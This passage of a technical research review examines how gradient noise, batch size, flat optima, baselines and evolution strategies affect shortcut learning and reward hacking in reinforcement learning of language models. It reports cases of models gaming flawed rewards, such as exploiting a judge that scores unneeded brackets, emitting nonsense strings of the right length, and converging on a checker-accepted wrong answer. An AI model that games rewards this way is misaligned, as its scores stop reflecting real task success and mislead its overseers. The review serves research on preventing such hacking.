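Jacobs and Burkholz also measured the effective rank of trained networks' weight matrices. Smaller batches gave a lower effective rank in an image model. In a language model with 162 million parameters, quadrupling the batch at a fixed learning rate raised the total effective rank by 0.6%, from 42,928 to 43,182, a small increase but larger than the variation between runs. Kazakov and Javat saw the opposite in GRPO training, where larger batches gave weight changes of lower rank, so the relationship between batch size and rank may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

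A simpler network may have learned a shortcut instead of the intended skill, since the shortcut may be the simplest strong pattern in the data. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) added a pixel that predicted the label to images of handwritten digits. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied on the digit and could outperform Muon. When the pixel was bright, SGD relied mainly on it, and Muon did better because Muon learned both features at once. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports that SGD also relied more than Adam on a coloured patch in the corner of handwritten digit images. These experiments compare optimisers, not noise levels, but they suggest that favouring the strongest pattern helps only if that pattern is the intended one.

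### Large learning rates and spurious features

*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of how training settings affect reliance on shortcuts. Its datasets contain a spurious feature, meaning an easy feature that predicts the label during training but not at test time. In Colored MNIST, for instance, a digit's colour agrees with its identity in 97.5% of the training images. That link doesn't hold in the test images, so a model that relies only on colour does badly on them.

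Accuracy on such test sets generally rose with the learning rate until training became unstable. The figures below are the lowest and highest accuracies across the learning rates tested.

| Data set and shortcut | Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, digit colour | Fully connected | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Colored MNIST, digit colour | ResNet-18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Colored MNIST, digit colour | ResNet-50 | 55.7% | 86.4% |
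| Double MNIST, a brighter second digit | ResNet-50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| MNIST-CIFAR, a digit beside the object | ResNet-18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, type of image damage | ResNet-18 | 35.2% | 47.8% |
| CelebA, link between hair colour and gender | Swin Transformer | 40.9% | 48.2% |

The CelebA figures are for the group of images on which the model did worst. The gains on CelebA were much smaller than on most of the artificial data sets, which matters because the artificial shortcuts are unusually clean.

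Barsbey and colleagues also varied the batch size, as one of several comparisons. With ResNet-18, accuracy ranged from 68.4% to 90.3% on Colored MNIST, 26.0% to 46.2% on MNIST-CIFAR and 85.4% to 96.6% on Double MNIST, about as widely as it did across learning rates. The paper lists the settings as 0.01 to 0.3333, which probably means one divided by the batch size, or batches of 100 down to 3. The lowest accuracies nearly match those of the standard batch of 100 at the smallest learning rate, so smaller batches appear to have reduced reliance on the shortcut.

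This is the most direct evidence that noise helps, but noise may not be the cause. Smaller batches also mean more updates per pass through the data. Barsbey and colleagues explain the learning-rate effect without invoking noise. In their account, the model follows the shortcut early in training and gets the few exceptions wrong. A large learning rate quickly makes its predictions more confident, and the standard classification loss penalizes confident errors heavily.

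Suppose there are two classes, 2.5% of the images are exceptions to the shortcut, and the model's scores for the two classes always differ by 1 in favour of the shortcut's answer. The exceptions then account for about 10% of the total loss. If the scores differ by 5, the exceptions account for 95%, and the updates mostly correct the model's errors on them. In the experiments, test accuracy correlated strongly with the exceptions' peak share of the loss during training. Full-batch training with large steps could produce the same correction.

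### A shortcut that the average gradient learns

A theoretical result shows even more clearly that networks can learn shortcuts without gradient noise. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a two-layer network trained on fresh batches. Each input is a list of d numbers, all either +1 or −1. The correct label depends on whether the first two numbers are equal, which is the XOR function. The third number is a shortcut that matches the label except in a fraction λ of cases.

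Neither of the first two numbers predicts the label on its own, so the gradient initially does little to move a network with small random weights towards XOR. The third number predicts the label directly. Near the start, the average gradient pushes each neuron's shortcut weight in proportion to ½ − λ, and once the signs of the neuron's weights agree, the shortcut grows exponentially. The XOR feature can grow at a similar percentage rate, but the steady push that starts its growth is about √d times smaller.

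When exceptions are rare enough, the network classifies almost all typical examples correctly and almost all exceptions incorrectly, even with enough data to have learned XOR without the shortcut. The growing shortcut also suppresses the intended feature, because examples that the network already classifies confidently contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

In this proof, the average gradient alone makes the network learn the shortcut first. LaBonte and Muthukumar require batches large enough for the random fluctuations to be negligible, and their simulations use 5,000 examples per batch for inputs with 100 numbers. The result shows that removing noise is not enough to prevent a network from learning a shortcut first, but it doesn't show what would happen with small batches.

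In simulations with more exceptions, some neurons went on to learn XOR, although others kept the shortcut. In an idealised version of the model, the shortcut stops growing once the classification margin reaches log((1 − λ)/λ), or about 2.2 when one example in ten is an exception, because errors on the exceptions then outweigh the gain from further confidence.

### Noise helps when the data contradict the shortcut

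Supervised experiments therefore give more support to the view that noise reduces reliance on shortcuts than to the opposite view, but only when the training set contains enough correctly labelled exceptions and the model learns from them instead of memorising them. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) shows how memorisation can prevent this learning. On Waterbirds, a dataset that links types of bird to backgrounds, a small model had an error of 26.6% on its worst group of test images, while models large enough to fit every training image had an error of at least 42.4%. A pressure towards simpler networks could help by making it harder to combine a shortcut with a memorised list of exceptions.

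Small batches may encourage a different kind of error, in which the model learns a coincidence that appears in one batch but not in the full dataset. *Watch Out Your Album!* (2025) proposes this for models that process images and text. It compared the gradients from ordinary examples with those from examples containing irrelevant private information. On TextVQA, a set of questions about text in images, the average similarity between these gradients was 78.4% with one example per batch and 84.6% with eight, so the irrelevant content disturbed individual updates more when batches were smaller. But the comparison doesn't show what the model finally relies on, and coincidences that differ from batch to batch should partly cancel.

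An exploit in reinforcement learning usually lacks the exceptions that make noise helpful in these experiments. The judge in Ackermann and colleagues' experiment gave high scores to unnecessary brackets, so greater confidence in using them did not produce a large corrective loss. If the reward is wrong in the same way every time, the exploit resembles what the third number in the XOR model would be if it had no exceptions. The average gradient then favours the exploit, and changing the batch size does not add the missing evidence against it.

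## Whether reward hacks sit at sharp optima

An exploit might still differ from an honest solution in the shape of the reward surface around it. If exploits occupy narrow peaks, where a small change to the parameters loses much of the reward, and honest solutions occupy broad ones, then anything that favours flat optima would steer training away from exploits. Noise might be one such influence. Ackermann and colleagues make the most detailed case that exploits tend to be sharp. In their experiments, penalising the length of the gradient greatly reduced reward hacking, but they did not test the effect of adding noise.

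### From a short gradient to an accurate reward

The aim is a policy that earns a high proxy reward in a region where the proxy is accurate. Ackermann and colleagues measure accuracy with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning rewards into preferences. It sets the probability that a judge prefers output y₁ to output y₂ at s(R(y₁) − R(y₂)), where s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The Bradley–Terry loss is low when the proxy assigns high probability to the judge's choices. Tracking this loss would require new comparisons throughout training, so they use the squared length of the gradient, |∇J|², as a substitute. They justify this substitution in three steps.

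Penalising |∇J|² favours flat maxima. The gradient is zero at the top of every peak, sharp or flat, so the penalty acts on the slopes. At a distance of 0.1 from the top, a peak with curvature 1 has a squared gradient of 0.01, and a peak with curvature 10 has a squared gradient of 1. A policy that is still moving therefore incurs a much larger penalty near the sharp peak.

The proof next moves from parameters to actions. It assumes that actions are continuous and that the policy draws them from a Gaussian distribution with a fixed spread, so training moves only the mean. If no small change to the parameters loses much reward, no small shift in the mean action does either. The proof also assumes that the proxy reward is smooth, meaning that its slope changes at a rate of at most β as the action changes. Two actions form a sharp pair if they are within a distance δ of each other but their proxy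 rewards differ by more than K. If the slope at the mean action is at most G, a sharp pair must include at least one action further than (K/δ − G)/β from the mean. A flatter maximum has a smaller G, so sharp pairs lie further into the tails of the Gaussian and are rarer.

Finally, sharp pairs imply that the proxy is wrong, provided that the true reward changes gradually. If the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, two actions within δ of each other differ in true reward by at most Lδ. The proxy's Bradley–Terry loss must then exceed the loss of the true reward by at least

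2(s(K) − s(Lδ))² × P,

where P is the probability that two actions sampled from the policy form a sharp pair. With K = 3 and Lδ = 1, the factor in front of P is about 0.098. If one pair in ten is sharp, the excess loss is at least 0.0098.

Under this bound, sharp pairs guarantee some error, but a judge can also be inaccurate without them, for example by wrongly giving the same high score to a whole neighbourhood of outputs. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this gap and warn that their method could even cause reward hacking if the proxy has flat but incorrect maxima. They saw no such case in their experiments.

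### Where language models break the assumptions

A language model samples from a discrete set of texts, not from a Gaussian distribution. The spread of its outputs also changes during training, usually shrinking as the model becomes more confident. Most importantly, there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two texts, and without one, "nearby actions" and "smooth reward" have no definite meaning.

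Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance by meaning, perhaps with the model's own internal representations. This measure suits the judge in their arithmetic experiment. Adding brackets to a wrong solution hardly changes its meaning, so if the judge's score jumps, the two versions form a sharp pair and the judge has made an error. But a correct solution and a copy with one wrong digit may also be close in meaning, and the true reward should jump between them. They concede that reasoning tasks may violate the assumption for this reason. The proof therefore motivates the method for language models but doesn't establish that it works.

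### The regulariser and its estimate

Gradient regularisation replaces the objective J with J − (γ/2)|∇J|², where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The update direction becomes g − γHg, where g is the gradient of J and H is its matrix of second derivatives. In one dimension this is g(1 − γH), which is smaller in magnitude than g where the surface curves upward, as it does at the foot of a narrow peak. The penalty therefore slows the early part of the climb but speeds up the last part near the top.

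For a model with a billion parameters, H has 10¹⁸ entries. The update needs only the product Hg, which a second gradient calculation can approximate:

1. Sample outputs, score them and compute the gradient g.
2. Move the parameters a small distance downhill, to θ − εg.
3. Compute the gradient g′ at the new position, using the same outputs.
4. Restore the parameters and update them along g + γ(g′ − g)/ε.

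In the mathematics experiments, γ and ε were both 0.001. The update then reduces to g′, apart from clipping, so each step uses the gradient computed at a slightly worse version of the model. Sharpness-aware minimisation, an established method for finding flat optima in supervised learning, works in almost the same way. The extra computation adds little to the training time, most of which is spent generating text. In one setup, generation took 7.4 seconds per update, while the time for the update itself rose from 60 to 150 milliseconds.

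Reusing the outputs in step 3 is a shortcut, since the shifted model would have produced slightly different ones. Ackermann and colleagues compared reused and fresh outputs on a summarisation task, with one run per setting. At the best penalty strength for each, the win rate was 58.4% with reused outputs and 53.0% with fresh ones. They attribute the difference to the higher gradient variance from fresh sampling. If they are right, the extra noise weakened this defence against reward hacking.

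### Reference resets

Training from human feedback often includes a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, normally the model from before training. A reference reset periodically replaces the reference with the current policy, which returns the penalty to zero. Earlier work used resets to stop the penalty from overwhelming the reward. Ackermann and colleagues propose that resets also regularise the gradient, because the policy has time between resets to settle into a flatter region.

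One test of this trained Pythia 1B, a small open model, to summarise Reddit posts, with a larger reward model standing in for the true reward. After each reset, the gradient norm spiked while the proxy reward rose, then fell once the reward had levelled off. The Bradley–Terry loss fell with it, as did sharpness, measured as the largest drop in proxy reward among 32 random changes to the parameters. This pattern fits the theory, but all three quantities might fall just because training settles down between resets.

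In theory, the best policy after k resets is the same as the best policy from a single run with a KL penalty 1/k as strong. Each round multiplies an output's probability by a factor proportional to exp(R/β), where β is the penalty strength, so k rounds multiply it by a factor proportional to exp(kR/β). In the experiment, resets and the equivalent weaker penalty gave similar proxy rewards, but resets gave a much higher true reward. Neither a weaker constant penalty nor one that weakened on a schedule did as well as resets. The path training takes therefore affects how far the proxy and true rewards diverge.

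Resets raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1% for Pythia 1B and from 54.1% to 70.2% for Qwen2.5 0.5B, but made little difference for Qwen2.5 1.5B (82.5% and 82.0%). It is less certain why resets help. An abstract under an earlier title, *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes resets as implicit gradient regularisation, while the later abstract describes them only as finding flatter regions.

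### Results with the explicit penalty

The explicit penalty beat both the KL penalty and unregularised training in every comparison below.

| Task and reward | Qwen2.5 model | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
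| GSM8K, rule-based reward | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, rule-based reward | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| GSM8K, model as judge | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, model as judge | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

AlpacaFarm is a set of general instructions, and its figures are win rates against reference answers. GPT-4.1-Nano supplied the preferences for the reward model and also judged the final outputs. For the 1.5B model, Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole pipeline with two more reward models. The gradient penalty beat the KL penalty each time, but with the most accurate reward model, reference resets did best, at 42.4% against 40.2%.

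The GSM8K figures are accuracies on test problems. The largest effect appeared with the judge that gave high scores to unnecessary brackets and made-up tags. Without regularisation, the gradient grew as the smaller model began to exploit this judge. That fits a sharp peak, but any behaviour that raises the reward quickly produces a large gradient while the policy is learning it. A batch gradient in GRPO training is also probably mostly noise, so the growth could reflect higher gradient variance as well as a steeper surface.

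Rule-based rewards gave a different result. On GSM8K, a correct answer earned up to 2 points, while the formatting checks together offered up to 3. Without regularisation, the 0.5B model concentrated on the format and lost accuracy. With the gradient penalty, it followed the format slightly less well but solved more problems. The formatting checks worked as intended, so favouring this easier part of the reward is closer to a shortcut than to an exploit.

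Ackermann and colleagues also trained the 1.5B model on MATH, a set of competition problems, and grouped the test questions by the initial model's accuracy on each question's category. The table gives accuracy in each group after 250 and 1,000 updates.

| Initial accuracy range | Before training | No penalty, 250 | No penalty, 1,000 | Gradient penalty, 250 | Gradient penalty, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
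| 0–20% | 11.7% | 15.2% | 14.3% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| 20–40% | 31.9% | 39.0% | 37.6% | 39.8% | 41.8% |
| 40–60% | 49.1% | 57.7% | 56.2% | 57.9% | 58.7% |
| 60–80% | 68.0% | 76.2% | 73.9% | 75.7% | 76.5% |
| Over 80% | 83.0% | 87.0% | 87.9% | 87.9% | 89.2% |

They interpret the unregularised run as reward hacking, in which the policy sacrifices performance on hard questions to do better on easy ones. The evidence for this is weak. After update 250, the easiest group gained 0.9 percentage points, while the other four lost between 0.9 and 2.3. A policy that exploits a reward should get more of it, but here the correctness score fell on most of the test questions. Overfitting or unstable training would explain the figures at least as well.

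These results also suggest that the penalty does more than protect against inaccurate rewards. With a rule that the policy could not exploit using brackets, the penalty raised overall accuracy on MATH from 54.8% to 57.6% and also helped on GSM8K. But a general improvement of about three points is too small to explain the judge experiment, where the 1.5B model reached 67.8% with the penalty and 1.9% without it, so the penalty clearly kept the policy away from an exploit in that experiment.

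### Sharpness in image generation and mathematics

Image generation fits the theory better than text because images have a natural measure of distance, the difference between their pixels. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 to raise the score of one reward model. They tracked the reward's sharpness, meaning how much a small change to the image could lower that score. When sharpness was higher, two other reward models tended to give lower ratings, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67. The measurements were taken over the course of training, so time could explain part of these correlations, as it could with reference resets.

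Kim and Sim then trained on a flattened reward, roughly the worst score within a small neighbourhood of the image and of the generator's parameters. With a method called AlignProp, flattening raised the training score from 24.93 to 32.02 on one set of prompts, and an independent score from 0.032 to 0.528. But methods of this kind differentiate through the reward model, so they can follow its most erratic directions. A policy gradient cannot, because it uses only the reward's value. Most of the evidence also comes from other reward models, along with a small study of 17 human raters.

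For language models, *Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) added sharpness-aware minimisation to GRPO and confirmed that it led to a flatter region. Random changes to the trained weights raised the loss by 0.060 on average, compared with 0.443 after ordinary GRPO. Accuracy on a single attempt stayed about the same for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model (15.2% against 15.6%), but the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 64.8% to 67.3%. The method included other adjustments, so flatness may not explain all of the improvement.

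Kim and colleagues explain the gain by arguing that flatness stops common correct answers from crowding out rare ones. They did not test reward hacking, but their analysis compares outputs that the checker accepts, which include successful exploits. If an exploit is already common, flatness should slow its growth relative to rarer honest answers, but if it is rare, flatness would help it survive.

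### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies look for good parameters without computing a gradient. Each round makes N copies of the model, adds Gaussian noise to all the weights of each copy, and scores the copies. The model then moves towards the copies that scored well:

θ ← θ + (α/N) Σ Zᵢεᵢ,

where εᵢ is the noise in copy i, Zᵢ is its reward after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and α is the step size.

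Evolution strategies improve the average reward of models sampled around θ. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the downward curvatures in all directions add up to T, the average around a peak with reward J is about J − ½σ²T. With σ = 0.001, a peak with reward 1.0 and T = 400,000 has an average of 0.80, while a peak with reward 0.9 and T = 20,000 has an average of 0.89. The lower, broader peak therefore has the higher average. If exploits are sharp, evolution strategies should find fewer of them.

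In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied evolution strategies to all the parameters of models with up to 8 billion, using only 30 copies of the model per round. Their evidence on reward hacking comes from a single task, in which they trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to give concise answers. The reward depended only on how close the reply's length was to that of a short correct answer, so a meaningless string of the right length scored perfectly. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced such strings when the KL penalty was absent or had a weight of 0.01. Models trained with evolution strategies produced none, even without a KL penalty.

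The comparison used four runs per setting. Its results table covers only models that did not hack the reward, so the averages do not reflect how often GRPO failed. A slightly larger KL weight of 0.0167 also prevented the hacking, and GRPO then reached nearly the same reward as the better evolution-strategies setting (0.911 against 0.919).

Qiu and colleagues suggest that a population of slightly different models has trouble reaching a hacked solution because nearby solutions score badly, but they present this as a hypothesis that still needs direct evidence. They also mention a simpler explanation. GRPO samples each token at random, so it may happen to produce a nonsense symbol and reinforce it. In their implementation of evolution strategies, every copy always chooses its most likely token, so the method may have avoided the exploit because it never tried it, regardless of how sharp the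 optimum is.

Later comparisons weaken the original paper's broader case. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, tested the same implementation of evolution strategies with two small models on four tasks, and GRPO outperformed it in seven of the eight comparisons. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, GRPO reached 56.4% with Qwen2.5-1.5B, while Qiu and colleagues had reported about 14% for GRPO with the same model. Qiu and colleagues' GRPO baseline may have been weak, which also casts some doubt on their conciseness comparison. Abdi and colleagues found that evolution strategies moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO did, and that the model lost some of its earlier abilities.

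Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, attribute these large movements to random drift along the many directions in parameter space that hardly affect the task. The expected squared distance is α²dT/N, where d is the number of parameters and T is now the number of rounds. With their settings (α = 0.00075, N = 30, 100 rounds and about 4 billion parameters), the formula gives a distance of about 87, and the measured distance was 87.28, compared with 1.00 for GRPO. After 400 rounds it had doubled to 173, as expected for a random walk.

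Despite this difference, the two methods reached similar accuracy, and Hoy and colleagues found no sharp drop in accuracy on the straight line between their solutions. Accuracy rose quickly along GRPO's direction of change and fell quickly past the trained model, while it changed much more gradually along the direction from evolution strategies. Both solutions did well on held-out problems with known answers, so a steep direction is not in itself a sign of an exploit. Both follow-up studies concentrate on accuracy, forgetting and weight changes, and neither includes a replication of the reward-hacking result.

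### From flatness to gradient noise

None of these methods is equivalent to using a smaller batch. Ackermann and colleagues changed the penalty and kept the batch size fixed within each task, at 256 for GSM8K and AlpacaFarm and 1,024 for MATH. Their results would support a benefit from noise only if noise had the same effect as their penalty. To leading order it does not, because the penalty that minibatch noise adds in supervised learning cancels when the policy samples fresh outputs.

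Noise could still act somewhat like an evolution strategy. Random updates keep the parameters moving around an optimum, so the policy's reward is averaged over nearby parameters and drops more at a sharp peak than at a flat one. With a high enough learning rate and a small enough batch, the policy might leave the sharp peak. Noise would also dislodge a policy from the intended solution if that solution were sharper than the exploit.

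The two-output example has this problem. Suppose A is the honest answer and earns 1, while the worthless B always earns 1.5. If the policy chooses B with probability 0.99, the gradient with respect to its logit is 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.005. Under an accurate reward of 1 for A and 0 for B, the gradient for a policy that chooses A with probability 0.99 is twice as large. Shifting the logit by 1 towards the other answer lowers expected reward by about 0.008 for the exploiting policy and about 0.017 for the honest one. The exploit is the flatter optimum because B's advantage under the faulty reward is half as large as A's advantage under the accurate one.

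In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a transformer on single-digit multiplication with a checker that accepted correct answers and also the same wrong answer to every problem. The model had only about 100,000 parameters, so they could train it with the exact gradient. At one learning rate, the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose by an average of 0.60 from about 0.13, and it rose in all ten runs. With GRPO and eight sampled outputs per problem, it rose by 0.66. The exploit therefore became dominant without any gradient noise, and sampling did not keep the policy away from it. However, the two setups differed in more than noise, and the experiment did not measure sharpness.

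## How chance decides: early lock-in and random drift

Because a policy generates its own training data, an error that averages to zero within one update can still have lasting effects. Most of the theory of this feedback concerns bandits, which are problems with a single situation and a few actions, called arms, each of which gives a reward. Answering one prompt with a language model is the same kind of problem with far more arms.

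### Equal variance, different outcomes

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) showed that the variance of the gradient does not determine how much harm this feedback does. The two-output example, in which A earns 1 and B earns 0, shows why. Suppose the policy starts at even odds and the baseline is badly chosen, at either −0.5 or 1.5. In both cases, half of the gradient estimates are +0.75 and half are −0.25, so the mean and variance are both 0.25.

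With the low baseline, the negative estimate comes from sampling B. The update makes B more likely to be sampled next, and another B pushes the policy further in the same direction. With the high baseline, the negative estimate comes from sampling A. The update again makes B more likely, but sampling B now raises the probability of A, so the next update tends to undo the mistake.

A committal update makes the sampled action more likely regardless of its quality. Low baselines produce committal updates because almost every reward exceeds the baseline. High baselines usually make the sampled action less likely, which slows learning but makes it harder for the policy to get stuck.

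Chung and colleagues compared such baselines on a bandit with three arms that pay 1, 0.7 and 0. The policy started with probabilities of about 0.6%, 12% and 88%, so it usually chose the worst arm at first. At each step, they calculated the baseline that minimises the variance, then added or subtracted 0.5. The variance is a quadratic function of the baseline, so both shifts give the same variance. With the lower baseline, the policy quickly settled on a single arm, which in some of the 15 runs was the 0.7 arm. With the higher baseline, all 15 runs reached the best arm, though some took longer.

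Some runs with the minimum-variance baseline also ended on the 0.7 arm. Chung and colleagues prove that this can happen at any step size, and that a higher-variance baseline set between the two highest rewards, for example at 0.85, reaches the best arm with probability 1. With that baseline, sampling the best arm raises its probability and sampling either of the others lowers that arm's probability, so every update favours the best arm. The minimum-variance baseline is a weighted average of all the rewards and can fall below 0.7. When it does, sampling the 0.7 arm makes that arm more likely. Setting a baseline between the two highest rewards requires knowing them, so the result is impractical as a method, but it shows that minimising variance isn't always best.

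The effect also appeared in a task with many steps, set on a grid of four rooms with goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 near the start and a goal worth 1 in the furthest room. Policies with low baselines became deterministic early and often earned less. When the baseline was 1 below the minimum-variance value, they got stuck without reaching any goal.

### Lock-in with two arms

The bandit results above are for the natural policy gradient, which rescales each update according to how strongly the parameters affect the policy's probabilities. With one logit per arm, sampling an arm of probability π changes its logit by α(r − b)/π, where α is the step size, r the reward and b the baseline. Because of the division by π, rare arms receive very large updates when they are sampled.

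In the two-output example with b = −1, sampling A raises θ by 2α/p and sampling B lowers it by α/(1 − p), where p is the probability of A and α is the step size. Chung and colleagues ran this example 100 times for 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The share of runs that locked onto the worse output rose with the step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%.

A streak can become permanent. Starting from even odds with α = 0.5, a first sample of B raises B's probability from 50% to 73%, and further samples raise it to 84%, 91% and 94%. The chance that the policy never samples A is the product of these probabilities, 0.50 × 0.73 × 0.84 × 0.91 × 0.94 and so on, which converges to about 0.24. With α = 0.1, each step is smaller, so the policy has more opportunities to sample A, and the chance of never sampling it falls to about 0.002.

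Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 removes the problem here, because both possible updates then raise the probability of A. But variance again doesn't reliably show which baselines are safe. Offsets of −1.5 and +1.5 from the minimum-variance baseline give the same variance, yet only the −1.5 offset leaves a positive probability of permanent failure.

The permanent lock-in these proofs establish depends on the natural gradient. The plain gradient multiplies the natural step by p(1 − p), which is about 0.01 when one arm has a probability of 99%. Chung and colleagues prove that plain policy gradients converge in probability to the better of two arms, but in their experiments, plain-gradient runs with a negative baseline could stay near the worse arm for a long time.

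### The committal rate

*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) quantifies the idea of a committal update with the committal rate, which can be calculated for any algorithm. The rate measures how quickly an action's probability approaches 1 when the algorithm samples only that action. If πₜ is the action's probability after t such steps, the committal rate is the largest exponent κ for which 1 − πₜ shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^κ.

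The threshold between escape and lock-in is κ = 1. If the probability of taking a different action at step t is 1/t, starting from t = 2, the chance that a streak survives to step T is 1/T. This tends to zero, so the policy is certain to try another action eventually. If the probability is 1/t², the streak has a ½ chance of lasting forever. A committal rate of at most 1 on every worse action is therefore necessary for guaranteed convergence to the best action.

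The plain softmax gradient without a baseline just meets this condition. As the policy approaches certainty, each repeated sample reduces 1 − πₜ by an amount proportional to (1 − πₜ)², so 1 − πₜ shrinks at order 1/t. It shrinks exponentially with the natural gradient and with the sampled version of a third method, the normalised gradient, which divides the gradient by its own length. The comparison by Mei and colleagues shows how sampling reverses the ranking of the three methods.

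| Method | Exact gradient | Gradient from samples |
|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax gradient | Reaches the best action at rate 1/t | Converges in probability |
| Natural gradient | Reaches it exponentially fast | Can fail permanently |
| Normalised gradient | Reaches it exponentially fast | Can fail permanently |

These failures come from sampling alone, since exact gradients lead all three methods to the best action. They are the clearest case so far in which gradient noise changes the solution and not just the speed. Mei and colleagues also prove that, without outside information about which action is best, an algorithm either converges to the best action with certainty but no faster than order 1/t, or converges faster but sometimes ends on the wrong action. Averaging over a batch of fixed size does not change this result. The analysis assumes that every reward is observed without noise.

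*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that subtracting the policy's average reward as a baseline is enough to make the natural gradient reach the best action with probability 1, although the variance of the gradient estimate is unbounded with or without the baseline. The baseline helps because, as a policy concentrates on one action, its average reward approaches that action's reward, so further samples of that action hardly change the policy. The proof uses the exact average, and with noisy rewards it also needs a learning rate that falls during training. The group mean in GRPO estimates the same baseline, so GRPO is much less committal than the examples with a baseline of −1.

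### Plain gradients escape, but slowly

Later work rules out permanent lock-in for the plain gradient on bandits. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proves that a constant learning rate leads almost surely to a best arm, because the noise in the updates vanishes on its own as the policy settles. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the guarantee to any constant learning rate, including rates too large for the usual theory of noisy optimisation to cover.

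Both guarantees concern the limit of infinite training. The exact gradient in the two-output example is p(1 − p), so a policy that rarely samples A improves very slowly. With a learning rate of 0.1, moving from a probability of 1% to 50% takes about 1,100 updates, and starting from 0.1% takes about 10,000. Many language-model runs last only a few hundred updates. Early bad luck can therefore decide the outcome of a real run even if the policy would have recovered eventually. Noise does not cause the slow recovery, since the calculation uses the exact gradient.

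One remedy is to sample from a different distribution that gives every action a minimum probability, and to reweight the updates to correct for the difference. Chung and colleagues prove that even the natural gradient then converges in probability to the best arm, with any bounded baseline, if the minimum falls more slowly than 1/√t. The reweighting raises the variance when the policy is close to uniform but lowers it when the policy is nearly certain of one action, which is where lock-in happens. This can't work directly for a language model, because no batch could cover all its possible replies.

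In all these results, the best arm is the one with the highest training reward, which is the proxy reward. If an exploit earns more than an honest solution, guaranteed convergence to the best arm means the policy ends up exploiting, and an early lock-in on honest behaviour would protect the designer. For lock-in to leave the policy with an exploit that exact training would have abandoned, the exploit must earn less than the honest solution, as a trick that collects partial credit might.

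### Selection, mutation and drift

Many exploits earn the same reward as an honest solution. For example, a checker that accepts a trick every time gives it a reward of 1, the same as for a correct solution. When the proxy reward is equal, random fluctuations could determine which of the two prevails.

Fabbricatore and Palyulin (2022), in *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning*, derived an equation for such fluctuations in a policy with two actions. They assumed natural-gradient updates, small steps and Gaussian noise in the rewards. Let x be the probability of the first action, r₁ and r₂ the mean rewards, and α the learning rate. The average change in x per update is

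u(x) = αx(1 − x)(r₁ − r₂) + (α²/2)(1 − 2x)m,

and the random change has variance 2D(x), where

D(x) = (α²/2)x(1 − x)d₁ + (α⁴/4)(1 − 2x)²d₂.

The coefficients m, d₁ and d₂ are positive and depend on the policy, the baseline, and the means and variances of the rewards. The first term of u, selection, moves probability towards the action with the higher reward. The second term, which Fabbricatore and Palyulin call mutation, pushes x towards ½. D is diffusion, the random movement of the policy.

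The names come from population genetics. Kimura's equation describes the share x of one gene variant in a population of size N. The average change is

x(1 − x)(f₁ − f₂) − μ₁₂x + μ₂₁(1 − x),

where f₁ and f₂ are the fitnesses of the two variants and the μ terms are the rates at which each mutates into the other. Its diffusion coefficient is x(1 − x)/(2N), which represents genetic drift, the random change in a variant's share because some individuals happen to leave more offspring. Matching the main diffusion terms gives N = 1/(α²d₁). A policy with a learning rate of 0.01 and d₁ = 1 therefore drifts like a population of 10,000.

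In the simplest model of drift, the Wright–Fisher model without selection or mutation, each generation is a random sample of the one before. A variant's share fluctuates until it reaches 0% or 100% and stays there, but its average across many populations does not change. If an exploit starts at 20%, the average can stay at 20% only if the exploit takes over in one population in five and disappears from the rest. In this model, a larger batch, which corresponds to a larger population, would delay the takeover without making it less likely.

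Noise does affect the odds once the rewards differ. Let the exploit's share change by sx(1 − x) on average in each generation, with variance x(1 − x)/N. Its chance of taking over from a share x is then

(1 − e^(−2Nsx)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)).

The table applies this formula to an exploit that starts at 20%.

| Exploit's reward compared with the honest solution | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
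| Slightly higher (s = 0.01) | 22% | 38% | 98% |
| Equal (s = 0) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Slightly lower (s = −0.01) | 18% | 8% | Almost 0% |

With a lot of noise (N = 10), the outcome hardly depends on the reward, but with little noise, the behaviour with the slightly higher reward nearly always wins. Reducing noise therefore helps whichever solution the proxy favours, whether that is the honest one or the exploit.

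### How softmax policies differ from pure drift

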